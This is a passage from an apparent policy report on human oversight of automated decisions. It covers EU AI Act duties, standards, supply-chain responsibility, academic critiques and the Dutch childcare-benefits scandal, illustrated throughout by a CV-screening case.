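A third instrument is a duty to design for oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems are those with a listed sensitive use or safety role, including CV-sorting software. Article 14 binds the vendor before it sells the tool, whereas California's rule binds the employer when it makes a decision.

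Under a right to human review, the affected person starts the check. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that firms make solely by automated means. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can request human intervention, give her view and contest the result. The applicant ranked 41st might have a claim under this article, since nobody read her CV.

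People who contest a decision have probably suffered an error more often than the average applicant. If humans review only contested decisions, even a mediocre reviewer may therefore do more good than harm, as with the borderline CVs in the previous section. But someone who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to ask for a review. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq questions whether people should have this right and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

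Lawmakers can also make someone liable for harm and let them decide how to prevent it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes software manufacturers liable for certain kinds of damage from defective products. The injured person does not have to prove fault.

Liability can affect human oversight in ways lawmakers did not intend. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a carmaker that expects the driver to take the blame has a reason to hand over control in an emergency, when a handover is most dangerous. US safety regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The timing fits this concern, though it does not show why the software behaved that way.

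### From a statute to a firm's procedure

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch or how much time she needs. The EU has usually regulated products this way since 1985, setting "essential requirements" in law and leaving the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. Parliaments cannot rewrite a statute whenever a screen layout changes, and engineers know more than legislators about testing a layout. But as the requirement moves down the chain, voters have less influence over the people who decide what it means in practice.

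| Level | Who decides | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The European Parliament and national governments in the Council | Voters, and the EU Court of Justice, which can annul the law |
| Guidelines | The Commission | The Parliament, by questioning it; the Court has the last word on what the law means |
| Technical standard | Experts on a committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Those bodies, and the Commission, which can decline to endorse the standard |
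| Firm's procedure | The vendor's managers and engineers | Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act |

#### The statute

Lawmakers delayed the duties for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for listed sensitive uses, including CV screening, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

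The Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Firms can therefore plan for a known date and the Commission cannot control the start, but the duties may begin before the standards exist. The Act generally applies to systems already on the market by a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

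#### The guidelines

On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They had been due by 2 February, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. The guidelines will not be binding even after adoption.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk duties by promising that a recruiter will approve every decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a tool for selecting job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter approves its choices. Human oversight is itself one of the high-risk duties, so it would be odd if promising it were enough to exempt a system from them.

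Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) lets providers exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already completed. The type and degree of human involvement may help the provider show that the system's task is that limited. A tool that only converted CVs to a common format might qualify. The tool in the CV case probably could not, because scoring individuals on their suitability for work is very likely profiling, which rules out the exemption.

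Splitting the tool into one module that extracts career histories and another that ranks them would not help either, because the Commission would treat the combination as a single system. A provider also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them.

By contrast, US rules on medical software give firms an incentive to include a human. Crootof and colleagues note that makers of software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid a costly regulatory process by designing it to keep a human in the loop. Firms therefore have a reason to include a doctor even if the doctor is unlikely to catch the software's errors. The Commission's reading removes that incentive at the classification stage.

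Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that 16 arbitral institutions, which administer private dispute resolution, warned in July 2026 that the draft guidelines could place duties on the wrong actors and obscure who is accountable. The institutions have a stake in the outcome, since some of those duties might fall on them. But their concern is legitimate, because the institution that administers a case may choose the AI tool while the arbitrators decide the case.

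#### The standards

The guidelines on classification do not explain what effective oversight requires. The Commission plans further guidelines on the high-risk duties, but most of the technical detail is due to come from standards. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has endorsed it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

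The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. In response, the two bodies allowed some drafts to skip the final formal vote if an earlier consultation goes well. They will address comments from that consultation only in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They call the measure exceptional and temporary, but firms could end up following a standard with known but uncorrected flaws.

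The first harmonised standard, which took effect in October 2026, is EN 18286, on the procedures a provider uses to manage quality (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still under development (Portail Qualité, Luxembourg). Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), describes the standard's scope as sector-neutral requirements and guidance for transparency and human oversight. Because it has to cover uses as different as CV screening and border control, it is unlikely to specify how many wrong rejections a recruiter should catch.

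It is also hard to find out who is writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the committee. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate the work and that standards with legal effect should meet the same openness requirements as other EU law.

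In its defence, the Commission said that seven of its officials follow the committee's work, that about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and that it will assess each finished standard before endorsing it. But its officials do not draft the standards or vote on them, and the Commission thinks it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as it meets the legal requirements. The Parliament can hold the Commission to account for endorsing a standard, but the people who chose its wording are much harder to question.

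#### The firm

Under the Act, most providers in the listed areas, including the CV vendor, assess their own compliance. With no harmonised standard to follow, a manager at the vendor might decide that showing 30 CVs and a "reject all others" button counts as effective oversight. A market surveillance authority could disagree once the duties apply, but perhaps only after a complaint. Until someone challenged it, the manager's interpretation of the phrase that legislators left open would stand.

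### Saying what the person is for

Crootof and colleagues attribute part of this vagueness to lawmakers, who often require a human in the loop without saying what that person should do. They distinguish nine roles for the human, which can overlap. This report adds the examples from the CV case.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible task in the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, unsuitable results or bias | Reopen the freight planner's rejection |
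| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Pause the emails after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain the rejection to the applicant |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Hear about her two years as a carer |
| Accountability | Be the one who bears liability or censure | Sign each shortlist |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values | Let the company state that a person is involved |
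| Friction | Slow the process down | Wait a day before confirming rejections |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keep a recruiter employed |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Explain the scores to department heads |

A recruiter may succeed in one role and fail in another, for example by being kind to every applicant who calls but missing most of the tool's errors. The roles can also conflict, since a reviewer who must speak to each applicant has less time to look for patterns across hundreds of CVs. If a law requires only "human review", the company cannot know which roles the reviewer should fill, and a court has little basis for deciding whether the company has complied.

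The paper's best-known idea is the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers assume that adding a person to a machine will simply combine the machine's skill at repetitive work with the person's understanding of context. Crootof and colleagues argue that the combination also creates new ways to fail, such as confusing screens and mishandled handovers. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers once used to divide up tasks.

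In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. Its captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards. Neither of the two helmsmen realised that the wrong station had control of the steering, because the on-screen notice was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Manual control, which a MABA-MABA view would treat as the safety measure, contributed to the accident.

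A case from Michigan shows that human review can help but doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. The state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to identify fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so human review may not explain the whole difference. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. If those reviewers did no better than the earlier ones, more than four in ten findings would still be wrong.

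Crootof and colleagues choose accidents that illustrate their point, so their examples can't show how often human-machine systems fail. But their view fits the meta-analysis in the previous section, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They advise lawmakers to specify the human's role, consider the context and regulate the whole system, as US law already does to some extent for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A rule for self-driving cars could require that drivers get an alert and enough time to assess the road before they take over.

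They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. Article 14 of the final Act does give oversight a purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That purpose describes corrective and resilience roles fairly well, but the vendor cannot tell from it whether the recruiter should be able to give an applicant reasons or simply stop the system.

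### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's output, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them assume people can oversee the algorithms, and that the evidence does not support this assumption.

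His second objection is that such policies can do harm even when they don't work. An agency can defend its use of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews the output, which gives the public a false sense of security and helps the agency and its vendor avoid blame. A useless check may therefore be worse than none, because without the reviewer the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

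Green would shift the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The justification would then be open to public review, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. His proposal doesn't cover the CV case, because it involves a private company, but the same approach there would mean testing the recruiter with planted errors before switching the tool on.

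One answer to Green is that most of his evidence is about correcting errors, which is only one of the nine roles. A person who rarely catches errors may still give reasons, slow down a hasty process or treat someone with respect. As Crootof and colleagues point out, a regulator may want a human in the loop for these purposes even if the system performs somewhat worse. Green could accept this and still object when an agency presents a dignitary role as a safeguard against errors.

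In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux agrees that overseers are unreliable but gives a different answer. He notes that democracies have long dealt with unreliable officials by building distrust into their institutions, for example by requiring officials to justify decisions, limiting their terms and having them decide collectively. He proposes designing AI oversight in the same way. Like Green, he wants institutions to stop assuming that the individual reviewer will succeed. The two differ mainly in how much they expect from reviewers once the institution has improved their working conditions.

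The results in the previous section support a moderate version of Green's first claim. Reviewers in the default-judgment study caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. But other reviewers did so badly that an agency should have to show that its human check works rather than presume that it does. The weakness of Green's remedy is that it relies on democratic bodies to scrutinise what they approve.

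### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From the mid-2000s until 2019, its tax administration wrongly accused many thousands of parents of fraud or demanded far more money back than was fair. Under an "all-or-nothing" approach, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share might have to repay the whole year's allowance. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, some because of small administrative mistakes.

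From 2013, the administration also used a model that scored applications for risk and sent high-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore had little basis for disagreeing with the score. The model was only one part of the scandal. In the best-known group of cases, human investigators had singled out a childminding agency and then treated the parents who used it as suspects.

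Even with better information about the scores, an official who correctly found that a parent had missed a small payment would have demanded the full allowance back, because the administration read the law that way. A reviewer can correct a system that misapplies a rule, but has little power when the rule itself causes the harm. The courts could have stepped in earlier, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years before deciding in October 2019 that the law allowed proportionate demands.

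In December 2020, a parliamentary committee led by the MP Chris van Dam published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law and faulted the legislature and the courts as well as the tax administration. Parliament had helped pass rules that left too little room for individual circumstances, and political pressure to be tough on fraud had grown after a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits. The government resigned in January 2021. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, again found failures in all three branches of the state.

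The committee's criticism of parliament is more credible because MPs were criticising their own institution. But the harshness had political support, which is a problem for anyone who expects democratic approval to prevent harmful systems. Green could reply that MPs had voted on the allowance law but not on the risk model, which the tax administration introduced itself. If the administration had needed approval for the model, it would have had to publicly defend its use of nationality. That might have stopped the discriminatory scoring, though probably not the all-or-nothing repayments. In 2020, parliament passed a hardship provision that gave officials more room to depart from the rules, which at least let a human reviewer act on what she found.

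### How lawmakers stay in the loop

Lawmakers have limited control over decisions they have delegated. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, remove them or change the exemptions through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Parliament and the Council then have three months, which they can extend, to block a delegated act, but they can't reword it. They have even less control over standards. The Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection once the Commission has published a standard's reference, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. Lawmakers can't veto guidelines, so if they disagree with the Commission's interpretation, they have to amend the Act.

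Review clauses bring some questions back to lawmakers. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year. The review could show that a harmful use is missing from the list, but it won't necessarily show that the people reviewing a listed system miss most of its errors. CEN and CENELEC report every six months on the standards and on how they have involved smaller firms and civil society. These reports go to the Commission, so MPs who want to know who shaped a standard have to ask.

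To ask useful questions, legislators need staff who can understand the answers. The European Parliament has a research service and a panel on science and technology. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. Its members have since relied more on other congressional agencies and outside experts. In-house staff make legislators less dependent on the firms and agencies whose systems they are trying to regulate, though having such staff does not guarantee good law.

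An inquiry can compel people to explain what regular reporting left out. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the Dutch tax administration, wrote a memo advising that the administration had wronged parents in the childminding-agency cases and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and MPs learned of the memo only in 2020, when she also testified before the committee. By then, many families had been in debt for years. A reporting duty can reveal problems sooner if lawmakers specify the right figures. For human review, those would include how many planted errors the reviewers caught and how many correct outputs they overturned.

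## How duties and information pass between suppliers

Figures on human review help only if they reach someone who can act on them. In the CV case, the logistics company could find out how many good applicants its recruiter misses, but only the vendor can change the scoring and only the model firm can retrain the model. Laws and contracts determine who must tell whom, and what each firm must then do.

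### Providers, deployers and model firms

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of a high-risk system, here the CV vendor, has the most. Before selling the tool, it must assess the tool's risks, check the data behind it, write technical documentation, set up a quality management system and register the tool in an EU database. The deployer, here the logistics company, has fewer duties. Reed and colleagues count five under Article 26: to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, look after the quality of the input data, monitor the system and keep its logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. They read most of these as duties of care, so the logistics company must have a monitoring arrangement that works but does not have to guarantee that nobody comes to harm. However, they call the duty to suspend absolute.

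The firm that trained the general-purpose model has its own duties under Article 53, because the Act treats a model as a component rather than a complete AI system. Those duties have applied since August 2025. The vendor's and the logistics company's duties don't start until December 2027, so for now the model firm must send the vendor information that the vendor has little obligation to act on.

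### Three ways to become the provider

A firm can also take on the provider's duties without having built anything. Article 25 names three ways in which this happens.

One way a company can become the provider of a high-risk system is to put its own name or trademark on a system that is already on the market. If the logistics company renamed the CV tool "FreightMatch" and licensed it to the hauliers it works with, it would become the provider of FreightMatch. The Act lets the parties divide the duties differently by contract, so the vendor could agree to keep doing the technical work.

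Another is to modify a high-risk system substantially. A modification is substantial if the provider's original compliance assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The vendor probably planned for customers to move the cut-off from 30 CVs to 50, but probably not for them to retrain the scoring on their own past hires, which could introduce a bias that the vendor never tested for. An instruction to ignore career gaps falls somewhere in between. A company that tried to fix the fault that hurt the freight planner might therefore take on a provider's duties, and a cautious lawyer could advise it to leave the tool alone and complain to the vendor. Vendors can avoid this by assessing a range of customer changes in advance.

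The remaining way to become a provider is to use a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Suppose the company had never bought a CV tool, and the HR manager had instead set up an ordinary office chatbot to rank all 600 applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the company would become the provider of a recruitment system and would have to produce technical documentation for it, even though it had never seen the chatbot's training data.

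When a firm becomes the provider in one of these ways, the original provider loses that role for that system but must cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access. Cobbe and colleagues had criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because a firm several steps from production could have become responsible for how someone else had trained the system, while the developer who controlled the training had no obligations. They feared that firms unable to assure compliance would claim it anyway. The duty to cooperate answers part of this criticism, but it does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's maker included this restriction in its terms, the logistics company would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the maker's help.

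### What has to travel down, and what comes back up

| What passes | From | To | Where it tends to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Model firm | Vendor | At the vendor, because deployers have no right to it |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Vendor | Logistics company | With the HR manager, unless the manager trains the recruiter |
| Notice that the company uses the tool (Article 26) | Logistics company | Applicant | With the applicant, who need not learn which model ranked her |
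| Monitoring results and warnings (Article 26) | Logistics company | Vendor | At the vendor, unless its contract with the model firm provides for more |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Vendor | Market surveillance authority | With the authority |

The model documentation must give the vendor a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. A separate annex lists what the model firm must keep ready for the EU's AI Office, which supervises such models. Only this second list includes methods for detecting biases in the data. If the model firm knows that its model associates career gaps with weak candidates, the vendor could argue that this is a limitation it should be told about. The model firm could reply that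 the finding is confidential business information, which Article 53 also protects.

Even a model developer that shares information freely can only describe its model in general terms. As Reed and colleagues note, it cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank using the model in Frankfurt and one using it in London, and the Act does not require it to.

Article 25(4) leaves this gap to contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The vendor could use the agreement to ask for test results on CVs with career gaps, advance notice of model updates and a named contact for faults. But the Act does not specify what happens if the model firm offers only its standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary template clauses.

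The vendor selects the information that reaches the logistics company. The instructions for use must state the tool's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, the measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, how well the tool performs for particular groups of people. The instructions are unlikely to mention carers returning to work unless the vendor has thought of that group.

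Information moves up the supply chain mainly when someone notices a problem. If the company has reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must suspend its use and tell the vendor and the authority. The company must report a serious incident to the vendor immediately, and the vendor generally has 15 days from learning of it to report it to the authority. "Serious incident" covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as well as deaths and injuries, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could qualify. But a single unfair ranking would probably look like an ordinary rejection to everyone who could report it.

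These articles don't oblige the vendor to tell the model firm, although only the model firm could correct the fault for all its customers at once. The vendor can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the model firm has broken the Act, but not about a bias that breaks no rule. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a guide for UK regulators, cites a proposal by Stanford researchers that would suit this situation. Users would report failures to the developer publicly, as programmers report software bugs, and the developer would notify everyone downstream when it changed or withdrew a model.

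Firms may also prefer not to monitor their systems closely. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence that a regulator could later use against the firm, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A duty to monitor reduces this advantage only if someone checks how well the firm monitors.

### The accountability horizon

These flows stop roughly at what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but beyond one or two steps it may not know who is involved. The chain can also change from one use to the next. In their example, a service that detects a face in a video may pass the image to a separate recognition service, which may alert a third system. If no face appears, the

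second and third services are not involved.

Some entries in Cen and colleagues' map of the supply chain show how quickly a supplier can become hidden from those further down it. In one, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. In another, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. IBM's clients would have to rely on IBM to tell them which model had handled a request. Further up the chain, OpenAI relied on Scale AI to produce and label training data. The vendor in the CV case may never learn who labelled the examples used to train its model to judge people.

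Cobbe and colleagues doubt that laws based on risk management, such as the AI Act, suit these chains, because often nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how people use it. Their view seems too pessimistic for a short chain like the one behind the CV tool. The vendor cannot see the training data, but it can run CVs with and without career gaps through the finished tool and compare the scores, which would reveal the fault whatever its origin. Their argument is stronger where several firms each add a layer, because then nobody may be able to test the whole system.

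Firms could see further along the supply chain by tracking the flow of data between their systems. Alternatively, suppliers could be required to check who their customers are and what they intend, as banks are, but this would show them only one or two further steps. The EU Court of Justice has also held that people have a right to know who received their personal data. If the company holding the data does not know the recipients' identities, however, it can name categories of recipient instead, so this right tends not to reveal recipients the company cannot already identify.

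Contracts can further obscure who holds which duties. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, who acts on the controller's instructions and has far fewer duties. Large AI suppliers typically describe themselves as processors in their service agreements, even where they use customers' data to improve their own products. On paper, this can make a small firm with no AI expertise the controller, giving instructions to one of the world's largest technology companies. The Court looks at the facts rather than the contract, but a customer who wants to challenge the contract's description has to go to court or persuade a regulator to investigate.

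### How concentrated the suppliers are

How much a buyer can learn by asking depends partly on whether it could buy elsewhere. Cen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence so far on how many suppliers there are and how the ties between them are distributed. For each of 36 starting firms, they used software to search Google month by month for partnerships, deals, investments and similar terms, collecting more than 13,000 documents in total. A language model went through each document twice to extract who supplied, funded, bought or regulated whom. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned organisations and doubtful ties, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties up to the end of October 2026.

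They checked 50 randomly chosen entries by hand. Forty-five were right in every field they examined, one gave the wrong status for a deal, and four could not be checked, for example because the page was gone. This suggests that the entries in the map are mostly accurate, but it does not show how many ties are missing.

To measure concentration, they took the ties between companies and calculated each company's share, s. They then added up the squares of the shares, which gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) that competition authorities use:

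HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one company has everything and close to 0 if many companies have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large companies that would produce the same index value.

| Ties between companies | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 |
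| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 |

The top tenth of companies account for 80 per cent of all ties, and concentration has broadly risen since late 2023 even as more companies have joined. Some of this concentration comes from the method, because searches that start from large model firms make those firms look central. The sources are also mostly in English.

The bigger difficulty is that a tie based on an announcement about a small pilot project counts as much as one based on a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would have shown higher concentration, and cloud computing figures that Brown reports also suggest this. In the first quarter of 2023, Amazon had 32 per cent of worldwide revenue from cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 23 per cent and Google 10 per cent. Those three shares alone give an index of about 0.165,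 roughly the same as if six equal firms shared the whole market. The figures are older than the map's and cover a different market, so the comparison is rough.

### What a small buyer can ask for

Cobbe and colleagues explain bargaining power by which firm needs the other more. The CV vendor depends on the model firm for its main product, while the model firm may have many thousands of customers and would lose little if one left. The model firm can therefore offer a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract, disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use the model, and reserve the right to change or withdraw it. A model firm that sells access over the internet also has much more control after the sale than a 1990s software maker that sold disks. It can alter the model after the vendor has tested it, which could suddenly make the vendor's instructions for use wrong.

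With few suppliers to choose from, the vendor's threat to leave is weak. More competition would not help much if every supplier kept the same things confidential. Brown expects small and medium-sized firms to have little bargaining power and suggests that regulators issue guidance on AI contracts, as Japan's government has done. With guidance, the HR manager would at least know what to ask for, though the supplier could still refuse.

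Large buyers can demand more of their suppliers, even from the end of the chain, if the suppliers want their business enough. US federal agencies are near the bottom of the map's ranking of who supplies whom, because they buy a great deal and supply little. Yet by 2023 the US government was restricting its purchases of critical software to products that met federal security standards. Small deployers might gain some of this power by buying jointly or by all requiring the same certificate.

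A contract doesn't guarantee that a supplier will do what it promised. Brown compares AI suppliers with electronics firms, whose codes of conduct forbid illegally mined materials. In 2021, Brazilian police found that companies had been taking illegal gold from Kayapó indigenous land since 2015, and some of it may have ended up in phones and game consoles. The buyers had rules for their suppliers, and some had audits, but any of the gold that reached the buyers had passed through several other firms first.

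Concentration among model suppliers makes a regulator's job easier in one respect. If a few firms supply most models, a rule that changes how they document those models reaches thousands of deployers who could never have negotiated the change themselves. This is a good reason to put some duties into law instead of leaving them to supplier agreements.

### Who should carry a duty

Lawmakers have to decide which firm should carry each duty. Three common proposals are to choose the firm that controls the risk, the one that can remove it most cheaply or the one that profits from the activity.

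#### Whoever controls the risk

This rule would avoid the mismatch between blame and responsibility that Thompson objects to. Brown traces the idea to the 1916 New York case *MacPherson v. Buick*, in which the court held that Buick should have tested the components it put into its cars. Neither the buyer nor the local dealer knew much about how Buick made its cars. Reed and colleagues extend the rule to AI by allocating responsibility according to each firm's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated firm that uses the system would remain primarily responsible.

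But the firm that controls a risk may not know where that risk will cause harm, as with the model firm in the CV case. The rule also rewards firms for giving up control, at least on paper, as suppliers do when they call themselves processors.

Duties are harder to assign for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer has no list of users to warn and cannot withdraw a faulty version. If duties depended strictly on control, the developer's would end at publication, even though it made all the decisions about training. The AI Act partly follows this view. It frees developers of open-source models from the duty to document them for vendors and the AI Office, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. However, Article 25(4)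 exempts other open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads a model for free may therefore need an agreement with a developer that doesn't know the vendor is using it, and the licence may be the only document they share.

In return, the vendor can keep a version it has tested, examine it as closely as its skills allow and retrain it to remove the career-gap bias without asking anyone. This suits a vendor with good engineers, but a small deployer without any couldn't use much of this freedom and would have nobody to ask for help.

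#### Whoever can remove the risk most cheaply

Economists favour this rule because it prevents the same harm at the lowest total cost. Brown builds it into his framework by asking who has the best incentive to deal with a risk and how regulators can keep down the overall cost of fixing it. Suppose the model firm could remove the career-gap bias for €400,000, and each vendor of a hiring tool could correct for it separately for €10,000. If 500 vendors use the model, separate corrections would cost €5 million, so the duty should fall on the model firm. If only 20 use it, separate corrections would cost €200,000, so the duty should fall on the vendors. The two approaches cost the same at 40 vendors, but because of the accountability horizon, a regulator and the model firm may not know whether the actual number is higher or lower.

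Under the rule, different tasks also fall to different firms. European civil society groups argued in 2022 that shifting all the duties for general-purpose systems to the firms that use them would make the systems less safe, because those firms lack the skills and access needed to change the systems. But the groups thought those same firms were best placed to arrange human oversight and to test a system for their particular purpose. In the CV case, the logistics company could test the tool on last year's applicants for a few thousand euros, whereas the model firm would have to repeat the test for every occupation.

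Even the cheapest solution may be too expensive for the firm that has to provide it. A haulier with twelve employees might be the best judge of its own applicants but have nobody who could design a test. Lawmakers who use this rule therefore need to ask who will pay, and they may have to let the small firm rely on a test the vendor has paid for.

#### Whoever profits

If a model firm earns money each time a vendor sends it a CV, it seems fair for the firm to bear some of the cost when things go wrong. Cobbe and colleagues object to rules that shield developers who "benefit financially from potentially unlawful" uses of their models. A firm with large revenues can also usually afford to investigate a fault.

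Profit is a poor guide to who can prevent a harm. An investor profits from the vendor without seeing the tool, and the logistics company profits too, because its recruiter reads 30 CVs instead of 600. A university that publishes an open-weight model may earn nothing from it and still be the only one who knows about a serious defect. Suppliers could also pass the cost on to deployers through higher prices. A rule based on profit makes more sense for deciding who should compensate people after a harm than who should test or document a system.

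Dividing the duties by task is probably the most workable arrangement for prevention. The model firm would disclose and correct what only it can see, the vendor would test the finished tool, and the deployer would check how the tool performs on real applicants and report back. The AI Act comes close to this for the vendor and the deployer. It is weakest for the model firm, which has only a general duty to disclose and to which no one has to report.

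### Colorado's retreat to disclosure

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that resembled the EU's approach. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to carry out impact assessments. The law would have exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some duties if they did not train the system on their own data. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and, before it took effect, replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

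The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments and relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, known limitations and how people should review its output. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system for important decisions, including those about jobs. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's part in it and give the person a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The state attorney general enforces the law.

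A small company in Denver would find this much easier to comply with than the EU's rules, and a rejected applicant there would learn more than the freight planner did. But the vendor would not need an assessment before selling the tool, so the applicant might be the first to discover the fault. Her explanation could also be no better than the documentation behind it, which leaves out anything the tool's engineers never looked for.

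## What engineers decide when they build a system

Engineers decide what to look for long before a recruiter opens the tool. In the CV case, the vendor's engineers had to decide what a good candidate is, whose judgement to check the scores against, where to set the cutoff for applicants, what to show the recruiter and whether anyone could undo a rejection. Each decision limits what a human reviewer can do later, and the reviewer may not know that anyone made it.

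### What counts as a good answer

Engineers need a set of right answers to test a scoring tool. Suppose the vendor has 5,000 old CVs. It could count applicants as good candidates if a recruiter invited them to interview, or if they were still in the job two years later. If it uses interview invitations, the tool will look accurate when it agrees with past recruiters, including any who disliked career gaps. Staying in the job is closer to what an employer wants, but nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. The same tool could therefore have quite different error rates under the two definitions.

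If the vendor pays people to grade the CVs, its engineers also decide what to do when the graders disagree. Suppose two of three graders rate a carer returning to work as weak and the third rates her as strong. A majority vote would label her weak, and the recruiter would never learn that the graders disagreed. If the engineers kept all three grades, the tool could send CVs like hers to a person.

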